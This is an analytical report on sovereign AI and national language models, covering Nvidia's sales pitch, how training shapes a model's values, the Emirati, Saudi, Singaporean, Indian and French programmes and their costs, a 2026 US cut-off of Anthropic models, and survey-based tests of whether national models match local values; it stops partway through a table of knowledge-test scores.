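# Sovereign AI: national language models and local values

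## The case for nation-built language models

Sovereign AI is AI that a country owns or controls. The term can mean the chips that run a system, the data that goes into it, the model itself, or all three. Since 2023, governments from Europe to Southeast Asia have funded it. Some of the money goes to national models, which are language models that a country's state or leading firms build or commission and present as the country's own. The usual argument for national models is that a language model reflects the culture and values of the people who made it, so a country that only rents foreign models also takes in foreign values.

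Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, made the best-known version of this case on 12 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, where he could tell governments directly what to do. He was speaking on stage with Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Huang had been promoting the idea since November 2023, and *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) traces it to European policy debates around 2020.

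According to Scaria, who covered the talk for the business news site Zawya, Huang argued that a country owns its data, which "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". The country must therefore refine that data itself, not let others do it, and own its "national intelligence". When Al Olama asked what he would do as the leader of a developing nation, Huang said he would build infrastructure, which he said was neither very costly nor very hard, and would first put the country's language and cultural data into "your own large language model". Al Olama replied that the UAE completely subscribed to that vision and was building language models and gathering computing power because of it, according to *NVIDIA CEO*, Caulfield's write-up for the company.

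In Scaria's wording, it is the data that "codifies your culture." This is close to a truism, since newspapers, court records and schoolbooks record how a society thinks. In Caulfield's shorter version, the same words follow a description of sovereign AI, so a reader will take them to be about the AI. That much bigger claim holds only if training carries the culture from the text into the model's answers.

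The "therefore" is also too quick. A country can own its oil and still buy petrol that somebody else refined.

### The seller's interest

Critics usually start by pointing out that Nvidia sells the chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes Huang and his company as a primary driver and beneficiary of the term. It cites reports that sovereign AI brings in roughly $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue, and identifies 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its ready-made computing centres. When Huang complained in June 2025 that Britain had no AI infrastructure of its own, Dale called the criticism "somewhat self-serving", because any such infrastructure would consist largely of Nvidia chips. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) grants that Huang may be right but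 advises ministers not to rely on the vendor's claims.

Christoph's approach is sensible. Huang had reason to give the speech whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence and should barely change a minister's view. His interest isn't evidence against national models either. Companies that sell access to closed models gain when governments don't build their own, but that doesn't prove that governments should. Huang's interest does suggest where a buyer might look for exaggeration. His claim of "not that costly" can be checked against budgets. A chip seller also has little reason to mention the cheaper arrangements on Christoph's list, such as contracts with several suppliers, the right to move models and data elsewhere, or source code held in escrow by a third party.

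Nvidia has since reworded its post about the talk. It changed the title from "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" to "Every Country Needs AI", and replaced "sovereign AI" in the text with "AI adapted for each country". The quotations from Huang and Al Olama are unchanged, and so is the explanation attached to the phrase, about a country's ownership of its data and of the intelligence it produces. That explanation fitted the old wording better, because a foreign company can adapt a model to a country. Nvidia does not say in the post when or why it changed the wording.

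### Where a model's values come from

Whether a model can carry a culture depends on how developers make one. There are four places where values get in.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer collects a large amount of text, cuts it into short pieces (words or parts of words), and has the model predict each piece from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The result is a base model, from which developers make later versions. Its values come from the text rather than from anyone writing them in. If most of the writing about marriage in the collection treats it as a decision between two people, the model will tend to continue a sentence about a wedding that way, and a sentence in which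 two families reach an agreement will be less likely. In continued pretraining, a developer repeats the procedure on an existing base model with more text, for example in a local language, which costs far less than starting over.

A base model only continues text, in whatever voice the text suggests. Post-training trains it to answer questions. People write good answers for it to imitate (training on chosen examples is called fine-tuning), or compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The people who write the examples and brief the raters largely decide whether a question about looking after an elderly parent gets an answer about duty or one about personal limits, and which questions the model refuses.

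A developer may also write a document of principles and use it during post-training, with people or another model grading answers against it. Or the developer may place written instructions at the start of every conversation, where the model processes them together with the user's question. These instructions are very easy to change.

Filters are separate from the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes them as smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model from responding when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and the main difference is that Fable has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses its filters to stop cyberattacks, but the same kind of filter can block a political topic.

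How many of these methods a government can use depends on its access to the model. A customer of a closed foreign model can write instructions, add filters, and sometimes do limited fine-tuning on the supplier's terms. If the model has open weights, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters for others to run and adapt, a country can also do continued pretraining and post-training on its own machines. Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can choose the text used for its initial pretraining.

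### Four arguments in one phrase

People who argue for sovereign AI tend not to distinguish between the reasons for it. The podcast summary in *Winning the Global AI Race* (Huang, Mensch and Midha, 2025) presents AI as culture, economics and national security "all rolled into one". That description combines four separate arguments, which are reasons for buying different things.

One argument for nation-built models is about ownership of data, which depends on law, contracts and where the machines are. A health ministry that wants to keep patient records in the country can run a foreign open-weight model on a domestic computer, without training its own. Renting from an American cloud company with a local data centre gives weaker protection. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues read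 this as an admission that the companies are still subject to American jurisdiction.

Building a model that is competent in local languages and facts takes text in the language, people who can judge the answers, and a developer willing to do the work. The developer's nationality matters much less. Mistral, a French company, has released a model for Arabic, as Dale notes. Gordon (2026) reported in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that Votee AI, a Hong Kong firm, trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000; its founder argued that AI without Cantonese is useless to the city's schools, hospitals and police. His argument reflects a fair worry that big American and Chinese developers will neglect local languages, and paying a developer to do the work is one answer to it.

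Local values are harder. The term here means what a country's people say they value in surveys, and researchers often compare a model's answers with those in the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs. These values are distinct from local knowledge. A model may know every public holiday in Thailand and still give advice about a quarrel with one's parents that reflects Californian values. They are also distinct from the government's position, which may be quite different from what people tell pollsters. To get local values into a model, a developer needs evidence of what those values are, control over post-training and the model's written rules, and a test of whether it worked. Whether the developer also needs control over pretraining is an open technical question, and the argument for building from scratch depends heavily on the answer. Researchers also need to measure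 how far existing models lean Western and whether national ones lean less.

The last argument is freedom from foreign suppliers, but complete freedom would require a country to produce nearly everything itself. Dale lists data, models, chips and data centres, each with its own supply chain, and concludes that China is arguably the only country that is sovereign in this strict sense. Nvidia itself depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on Dutch machines. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) calls self-sufficiency a logistical impossibility for most countries and instead defines sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Huang's own remedy also leaves countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because American export controls held up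 the Nvidia chips, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

Under a looser definition, sovereignty means only that nobody abroad can switch the system off. A country meets that definition if it has downloaded an open-weight model and has the machines to run it. The developer cannot recall the copy, but it can decline to release later models. A country worried about that has a real reason to be able to train its own.

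Two of the six motives Dale lists, building up a domestic industry and keeping the freedom to regulate, fall outside these four arguments. The first matters a good deal to the governments.

### The reasons governments give

In the UAE, Al Olama simply adopted Huang's argument. The Emirati press has since made the cultural part of it more sharply. The National's editorial *It's time to teach AI* (2026) complains that the world's information passes through English and Western cultural assumptions, and credits Emirati work on Arabic with making the internet more representative. This argument is about both values and language, and the language part is easier to act on.

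Saudi Arabia's emphasis is industrial. Gordon describes sovereignty in the Middle East and much of Asia as a bet that a homegrown AI sector will pay off economically, while in Europe it means keeping personal data at home. In early September 2026 Humain, a company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic-language model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. This is a reasonable way to get good Arabic or to give a Saudi company something to sell, but it makes little sense as a route to independence from foreign suppliers.

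Singapore has made the most modest case. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, said the government funded SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, to drive innovation in the region, build research capability and develop talent. He said that SEA-LION was not a frontier model (one of the strongest available at a given time) and was not competing on global leaderboards, and that its merit was its grounding in regional context. He discussed culture, including the different ways Indonesian families make medical decisions, but left it to the teams who build applications to understand such things. He argued mainly for regional competence and industrial development, and did not promise that the model would hold anybody's values.

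India's position is more diplomatic. Sovereign AI and a possible coalition of "middle powers" were central topics at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). At the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. Membership is compatible with sovereign AI if sovereignty means a stronger position inside the American supply chain, but hard to reconcile with it if sovereignty means leaving that chain.

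The clearest statement about values comes from a French company, Mistral. DT Next's *Europe's AI 'champion' eyes tech giants in US* quoted its head, Arthur Mensch, as saying in 2024 that AI models were "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways". Mensch has a commercial interest in this view, since European customers who share it have an obvious reason to buy from Mistral. In an interview with the French Tech Journal, he accepted that building a model involves selecting values, and said Mistral's approach was to let developers and users build in their own. That is an argument for models that people can adapt, which a ministry in Jakarta could use as well as one in Paris, without either having to build its own.

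### The cut-off of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the argument from dependence rested mostly on what the United States might do. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them. It also reported that OpenAI had limited its own new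 model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request.

French politicians drew the conclusion immediately, without appealing to culture. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected their reactions. Benjamin Haddad, the minister delegate for Europe, said Europe could not settle for being an open market for technologies that others design and control. Jordan Bardella, leader of the far-right National Rally, said that nations without their own models would depend more and more on the choices of other powers. In a speech at the VivaTech fair in Paris a week later, President Macron called for a preference for European technology (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*).

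The episode did strengthen the argument from dependence by showing that an American administration can and will withdraw a commercial model worldwide within hours. It also exposed a weakness in the infrastructure-first version of sovereignty. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that hosting data and computing power in France would not have kept an American service running, and concluded that France and Europe must build up their own frontier research. A country that had followed only the first half of Huang's advice, and filled its new data centre with rented American models, would still have lost Fable 5.

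It is less clear that a national model is the remedy. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does, which gives other countries a second source beyond the reach of American controls, though they would then depend on Chinese models instead. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" status that would restore access for allies, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe would do better with alliances and smaller, more efficient models than with an all-out race, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost.

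How much weight to give Wachter's view depends on what a country would lose in a cut-off. If it would lose the ordinary services that now run on AI, a decent model on domestic machines is a real safeguard, and it matters little who trained it. But the June order cut off only the world's most capable models and left the ordinary ones running. A model like SEA-LION, which its own government does not present as a frontier system, would probably have been a poor substitute for the most capable models.

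## How national models are built, and on whose base

Singapore has built its national model, SEA-LION, in three ways since 2023, all under the same name. AI Singapore, the state-funded programme behind it, trained the first version from scratch, made later ones by training American and Chinese models further on regional text, and did only the post-training for a version it released in May 2026. When a government announces a national model, the label may not show which parts of the work its own people did.

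### Four ways to get a model

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options for governments. Some of the researchers who wrote it built SEA-LION or Apertus, Switzerland's public model, so they know what the work costs.

A developer that trains from scratch starts with random parameters and does all the pretraining itself. The computing involved is usually measured in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour. According to Lu and colleagues, training the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, on some 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) took about 6 million GPU hours. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on 2.8 million hours, or $2 an hour. At that price the Apertus run would cost $12 million. Christoph gives more than 10 million hours for Apertus, which would cost over $20 million. The gap probably comes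 from the smaller Apertus model and the trial runs, since developers tend to report only the final run. Salaries and the machine itself are extra. Switzerland already had a new public supercomputer with about 11,000 suitable chips, and its arrival prompted the project.

In return, the country chooses the text, the post-training and the terms of release, and nobody else's licence applies. It still needs foreign chips.

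Smaller models take much less computing to train, because the computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Saudi Arabia's *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview* has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.2 trillion tokens. By that rule, it took about a thirtieth of the computing of the large Apertus model. Its developers trained it from scratch, but 4 trillion of the tokens were English and the rest a mix of English and Arabic. So even a model that a country trains entirely by itself may have learned mostly from writing produced elsewhere.

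Continued pretraining is much cheaper than training from scratch. For the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3, AI Singapore took a Llama model from the American company Meta and trained it on another 200 billion tokens. According to Lu and colleagues, this took 76,160 GPU hours, or about $150,000 at DeepSeek's price per hour. Meta had used between 6.4 and 7 million GPU hours to train models of that size, so Singapore added about 1% to the total. The country gets a copy that it can run anywhere and change again. It doesn't control what text the base model was trained on, and often can't find out, because most developers who publish weights don't publish the training text.

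A base model may also split Arabic text into many small tokens, which makes it slow and expensive to process. *ALLaM* (2024) describes how the Saudi team added Arabic tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary before training the model further.

A country can also skip pretraining and do only post-training. This is usually the cheapest route, though the cost depends on the method. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent about $530,000 on a single stage of trial-and-error training for one of its models, more than three times the estimate for SEA-LION v3. The country has the same rights over its copy as it would after continued pretraining, but it has changed the model less.

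Finally, a country can pay a foreign developer to do the training. What it controls afterwards depends on the contract and the licence.

### The five programmes

Several programmes have used more than one of these routes. The table gives recent versions with their dates, because most of these developers release something new every few months.

| Country and model | Builder | Base | Public money | Recent version |
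|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi | From scratch | State-funded; no separate figure | Falcon-H1 Arabic (January 2026) |
| UAE: Jais | Inception (part of the Emirati group G42), the AI university MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras | From scratch; some 2024 versions on Llama 2 | No separate figure | Jais 2 (December 2025) |
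| UAE: K2 Think | MBZUAI, with G42 | First version on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B; second on the university's own K2-V2 | No separate figure | K2 Think V2 (January 2026) |
| Saudi Arabia: ALLaM | The state data and AI authority, later Humain | Both Llama 2 and from scratch | Part of Humain's funding | ALLaM 34B (August 2025) |
| Saudi Arabia: humain-m3 | MiniMax, for Humain | MiniMax-M3 | No price in the announcement | Research preview (September 2026) |
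| Singapore: SEA-LION | AI Singapore | Version 1 from scratch; later ones on Llama, Gemma and Qwen | S$70 million for the whole national programme | Version 4.5 (May 2026) |
| India: Sarvam | Sarvam AI, a private start-up using subsidised public computing | Sarvam-M on Mistral Small; others from scratch | Part of the IndiaAI Mission, about ₹10,372 crore ($1.2 billion) | Sarvam 105B (February 2026) |
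| India: BharatGen | A university consortium led by IIT Bombay | From scratch | About ₹988 crore from the same mission | Param2 17B (February 2026) |
| France: Mistral | Mistral, a private company | From scratch | Mostly private; the state investment bank holds a stake | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) |

The figures in the money column are hard to compare. The IndiaAI Mission pays for computing, data, start-ups and training courses as well as models. Mistral is a private firm, though the French state has backed it and buys from it. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply AI to their civil services from European data centres.

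Apart from France's, the Emirati programmes have done the most pretraining of their own. Lu and colleagues list about 18 trillion tokens for the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1, but only about 317 billion for its Arabic version, roughly half of them English. That is far too few to train a model of this size from scratch, so the institute evidently adapted its own earlier model. Singapore uses the same technique, but the Emirati base model is domestic.

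The countries have also changed their approaches in different ways. Singapore started by training from scratch but later abandoned that approach. The makers of K2 Think started with a Chinese base model and then replaced it with their own. Sarvam adapted a French model in 2025 and presented much larger models of its own in February 2026. Saudi Arabia first adapted Llama, then trained from scratch, and then placed an order in Shanghai.

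### What Singapore added to Qwen

AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 because it wanted people who knew how to do it, and because the licence for the first Llama model ruled out commercial use. The models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. By the time of version 2, several good open models had permissive licences, and the leading developers were training on more text than a government team limited to legally usable data could match. The team therefore switched to continued pretraining and went up to 70 billion parameters. It reduced the size to 27 billion for version 4 because users in the region found the large models too expensive to run.

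In November 2025, AI Singapore released another version 4 of SEA-LION, this time built on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore uses whichever open model suits it at the time. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from its digital development agency, IMDA, lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as bases for SEA-LION. TechNode accurately reported the November release as a move away from Meta's models, though that description makes it sound like a change of allegiance.

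Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and that the Singapore version got over 100 billion more in Southeast Asian languages. The addition was about 0.28% of the original amount.

A text's share of the training tokens doesn't measure its influence, so it would be wrong to call the model 99.7% Chinese. Training keeps adjusting the same parameters. Later text can therefore overwrite what the model learned from earlier text, and the last text used in training matters more than its share of the total would suggest. A model that gets a lot of new text in one language may lose some of its ability in another, which developers call catastrophic forgetting. The ALLaM team found that adding machine-translated Arabic to the training mix helped to reduce it.

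Dividing by the 36 trillion tokens also understates how much AI Singapore added in Southeast Asian languages, because that total covers 119 languages and dialects, and most of it has nothing to do with the region. If, for illustration, 0.2% of it was in Southeast Asian languages, that would be 72 billion tokens, and AI Singapore would have more than doubled the amount.

Post-training comes next and has the most direct effect on how a model answers, though it uses far less text than the trillions of tokens in earlier training. For the 70-billion-parameter version 3, the team used 12.3 million question-and-answer pairs in English and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages.

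Token share looks even less useful as a measure for version 4.5, because it puts Singapore's contribution at zero. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the model's official data sheet, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B as the base and describes post-training that "consists solely of distillation and model merging". In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token. Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one. The larger model here was Qwen3.5-397B, also from Alibaba. AI Singapore supplied the examples, in English and seven regional languages, and ran the tests.

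This is a sensible way to improve the Thai or Burmese of a model that fits on modest hardware. It is a much less promising way to give the model values that differ from Alibaba's, because the small model learns by copying Alibaba's large one. AI Singapore can influence the result through its choice of examples, but probably not by much.

AI Singapore also warns that version 4.5 "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to whoever uses it. IMDA's page, last updated in January 2026, describes SEA-LION models as safety-tuned for the region. That may be true of older versions, but most of version 4.5's refusal behavior likely comes from Alibaba.

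### Saudi Arabia's order from Shanghai

The Saudis had done substantial work of their own before they turned to MiniMax. In 2024 the ALLaM team adapted Llama 2 at three sizes, partly as practice for training from scratch, because pretraining is too expensive to test every decision at full scale. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, which scored clearly better in the team's tests than the adapted Llama of the same size. After Humain took over the project in May 2025, it trained a new 34-billion-parameter ALLaM from scratch, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* reported that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators checked and refined the training data.

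Humain's announcement of humain-m3 on 3 September 2026, carried by GDN Online, describes a 428-billion-parameter model that Humain commissioned and MiniMax delivered, with further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. The base, MiniMax-M3, had come out only three months earlier. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* gives the base the same size but puts its active parameters at only about 23 billion at a time, which makes it much cheaper to train than its full size suggests. Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives an estimate for the Arabic training of about 1.6 times the computing needed for the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3. That would cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars in chip time, excluding the data and whatever MiniMax charged.

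Humain says that humain-m3 had the highest average score of the leading models it tested on seven Arabic benchmarks. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) gives the average as 89.37%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also calls humain-m3 the first large model designed specifically for Arabic, but Jais and ALLaM were built for Arabic earlier. If the results of Humain's own tests hold up, a foreign developer with a strong base model and enough Arabic text can produce a top-scoring Arabic model within months. Humain's own 34-billion-parameter model is less than a tenth the size of humain-m3, which may be why Humain commissioned the larger one.

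Commissioning looks weakest on control. Humain planned to publish the weights under the MiniMax Community License, so terms written in Shanghai would govern Saudi developers' use of a model that their own national company paid for. The weights were also to be published only after safety training and alignment, the stage that most determines what a model refuses, and the announcement didn't name who would do it. A government that cares about values should want to control that stage itself, even if it buys everything else.

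Humain's funding is not all for its models, since the company also runs a cloud business and plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. The oil company Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 as part of a deal for 49% of the firm, and the sovereign wealth fund keeps 51%, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. In November, Humain promised to own its entire stack, "engineered, operated and built in the Kingdom", according to Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*. Alhamawi also reports that a 3-trillion-parameter open-weight model will be available in Saudi Arabia in December, but that does not mean the model was made there.

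Humain's order fits a wider change. In 2024, Gulf developers who wanted a foreign base mostly took Llama 2. Since then, K2 Think and SEA-LION have used Qwen, and humain-m3 uses MiniMax. For a government worried that the US might cut it off, a downloaded Chinese model is a reasonable hedge. But the cultural argument for national models began with the fear that Western text gives models Western values. If it does, Chinese developers' choices also shape their models' values, and a government that switches to a Chinese base still has foreign values to correct.

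### Are they worth the money?

The investor Nathan Benaich (2025) argues against these programmes in *'Sovereign AI' is political branding*. He calls sovereignty over models "symbolic if the foundations remain foreign", referring to foundations such as chips, software and data work. He adds that newer models overtake old ones every quarter. His example is Mistral, which France celebrated as a breakthrough until more efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek passed it.

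Christoph's objection is budgetary. He thinks a finance ministry should ask what bargaining power a model provides and what else the money could do. He points out that the Swiss could have bought commercial access to stronger models than Apertus for a similar amount. Because they give Apertus away, they also can't withhold it from anyone, so he would classify it as research or standard-setting, not sovereignty. The Guardian's *Governments are spending billions on their own ‘sovereign’ AI technologies* (2025) reported similar warnings from experts who would put regulation, data security and skills first.

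National models fine-tuned from foreign ones are not expensive, although critics also complain that they are. The expensive models, including the critics' main examples, Mistral and Apertus, were trained from scratch. Singapore's S$70 million (about US$51 million) paid for two years of a national programme that includes a separate speech model, research and the training of engineers. Huang's "not that costly" is a fair description of fine-tuning, but less so of the data centres he was also recommending.

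Benaich is right that models date quickly, but this is a better argument against pretraining at home than against adaptation. Adapted models date too. SEA-LION moved from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3.6-27B in six months, and AI Singapore's changes to the first model's parameters were of little use in the second, because different models store knowledge differently. The team has to adapt each new base afresh or fall behind. But it can reuse its data and tests, and another round at around $150,000 of computing is bearable, while a country that trained from scratch has to find millions again.

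Supporters also say that these projects build skills. Lu and colleagues warn of "capability debt": a country that waits will find it harder to catch up, because much of the know-how comes only from practice. This was a good reason to build SEA-LION v1, whose stated purpose was to learn, but it is a weaker reason for the later versions. Alibaba gave technical support for the post-training of version 4, and distilling one Alibaba model into another teaches a team little about pretraining. Engineers can also leave. Still, knowing how to test and adapt foreign models is useful to a government that will mostly be buying them.

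The best argument for national models is that they can serve neglected languages. When the SEA-LION team started, it found no good test sets for Lao or Khmer, so it made its own. It also had to collect material on subjects such as rural farming and the lives of migrant workers through interviews, because little of it was online. Large foreign companies had little commercial reason to do this work. Thailand and Indonesia joined in and now have local variants. Coverage is still uneven, however. The data sheet for version 4.5 lists seven regional languages, Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, but not Lao or Khmer, which Lu and colleagues name among the poorly covered languages that justified the project.

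Adapting a model is cheap, but it depends on somebody else paying to pretrain the base and publishing the result. So far, Singapore has been able to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, which is a stronger position than being tied to either. If they all stopped publishing, it would have no new models to adapt. Apertus is a useful fallback because its makers publish their methods along with the weights and want other countries to build on it. But its first version was well behind the best models, so a country that had to rely on it would get a weaker model.

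## Whether national models hold local values

A government that pays for a language model partly to reflect its people's values can test it with the same questions pollsters asked the public. Researchers have done this with models from India, China and Poland, among others. All of the Chinese models tested and several of the Indian ones gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of people in their own countries. There is serious dispute about how much a language model's survey answers mean.

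### How to poll a model

The researcher gives the model a survey question with its answer options and tells it to reply with only one of them. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the researcher repeats the question many times and counts the answers. With an open-weight model, the researcher can instead read the probability the model assigns to each option. Both methods give a share for each option, such as 70% "acceptable" and 30% "unacceptable", which can be compared with the shares among a country's respondents. Careful researchers also shuffle the options, since an option's position in the list tends to affect how often models choose it.

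Researchers often show the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which plots each country as a point based on its answers to ten questions in the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. A model that answers the same ten questions can be plotted too.

Tests of local knowledge look similar to tests of local values, but they use questions that have a right answer, such as "Which god do Hindus worship in the form of a monkey?" Answers to a values question, such as "Is drinking alcohol morally acceptable?", are opinions, and the spread of those opinions differs from country to country.

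### Six Indian models

The most direct test of national models comes from Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Culturally Distant*. They began with five "Indic" models, which developers had trained for Indian languages, and added Sarvam-M in a revised version. The six are small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and most are adaptations of Llama, Gemma or Mistral models. The team gave them 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ noticeably, and scored each model with what they call the Cultural Alignment Differential:

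CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

Sim is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It equals 1 when the model's answers split exactly as the population's do, and 0 when the two have no answer in common. A negative CAD therefore means the model is closer to American opinion.

The same CAD can be a large or a small part of the lean that is possible on a question. A model's distances from two populations can't differ by more than the populations' distance from each other, so the largest possible CAD is 1 − Sim(India, US). Dividing by it gives a normalized score that runs from −1, fully American, to +1, fully Indian:

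nCAD = CAD / (1 − Sim(India, US))

The same CAD gives an nCAD further from zero when the two countries' answers are more alike. For example, if the CAD is −0.1 and Indian and American answers have a similarity of 0.6, the nCAD is −0.1 / 0.4, or −0.25. If their similarity is only 0.1, the nCAD is −0.1 / 0.9, or about −0.11.

Sarvam-M, the strongest of the six, had an average nCAD of −0.22, slightly further towards the United States than the Mistral model it was built on. Two others, Krutrim-2 and Nanda, also leaned towards the United States. The remaining three had a CAD near zero, and none of the six leaned significantly towards India.

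The first version of the study reported a much stronger lean toward American opinion, with a score of −0.47 for even the least American of the Indic models, Aryabhatta. The revised version doesn't support that score. In it, Aryabhatta's average similarity is 0.59 to Indian opinion and 0.57 to American opinion, so the model is very slightly closer to Indian opinion.

A score near zero is not much of an achievement either. A model that spreads its answers almost evenly over the options will be moderately close to any population whose opinions are divided. Two of the three "neutral" models, Airavata and Gajendra, scored barely above chance on questions about etiquette, so they may simply not have had much of a view. Sarvam-M has the opposite problem. On whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, it put 98% of its probability on "very bad". Among Americans 63% chose that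 answer, and among Indians 17%, while 53% of Indians thought military rule would be very or somewhat good. (A ministry might well prefer Sarvam-M's answer to its citizens' answer, which is a reason to be careful about what one asks for under the name of local values.)

The finding that people are most likely to repeat, that an average American is a better guide to Indian values than any Indic model, holds for only some of the results. On the values map, the United States lies nearer to India than any of the six models do when researchers ask the questions plainly in English. Under some other prompts Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States was, though its Mistral base was closer still. On the 94 opinion questions, Americans had an average similarity to Indians of 0.48, while four of the six Indic models scored between 0.54 and 0.61. Some of that closeness probably comes from the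 evenly spread answers, so it is safer to say that the Indic models are no better than the foreign models they came from.

### Chinese models, American answers

The Indian results could be due to the foreign base models. China is a better test of this explanation because its large developers pretrain their own models and choose their own training text.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and two versions of Qwen, with ten American ones. They used 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, and a separate 36-item questionnaire on moral intuitions. They put each item to each model 20 times and compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. They first rescaled every set of answers so that a habit of giving high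 ratings would not be mistaken for a value. The similarity score runs from 1 for the same pattern of answers to −1 for the opposite pattern.

All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, the effect of the respondent's nationality was −0.30, meaning that a model's answers were on average 0.30 less similar to a Chinese person's than to an American's. The offset for Chinese-made models was 0.03, which, given how the team coded the variables, implies gaps of about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones. These figures come from 15 models, because the other five refused to answer some items, such as the one on abortion. On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference.

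A few topics account for much of the gap. The Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than the Americans did, and corporal punishment more justifiable. The models' answers were closer to the Americans' on all three topics, and the answers from Chinese-made models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than those from American-made models.

Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons, because the developers keep their training data secret. About half the text on the web is in English. Some Chinese developers may have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Post-training usually aims to make a model helpful and harmless, and this may impose a particular idea of harm. All three would apply to a new national model unless its developers worked to avoid them.

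So pretraining a model domestically isn't enough to give it local values. But the Chinese results don't show that domestic pretraining is useless, because these companies wanted to sell a good model, and nothing suggests they were trying to match a survey of the Chinese public.

### What the models know

Supporters of national models might settle for local knowledge, which is easier to teach than local values. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, tested models for this knowledge with multiple-choice questions in six languages, from sources such as naturalization tests and school exams. For five of the languages, the table compares the home or regional model with OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024).

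| Questions | National or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7% | 87.6% |
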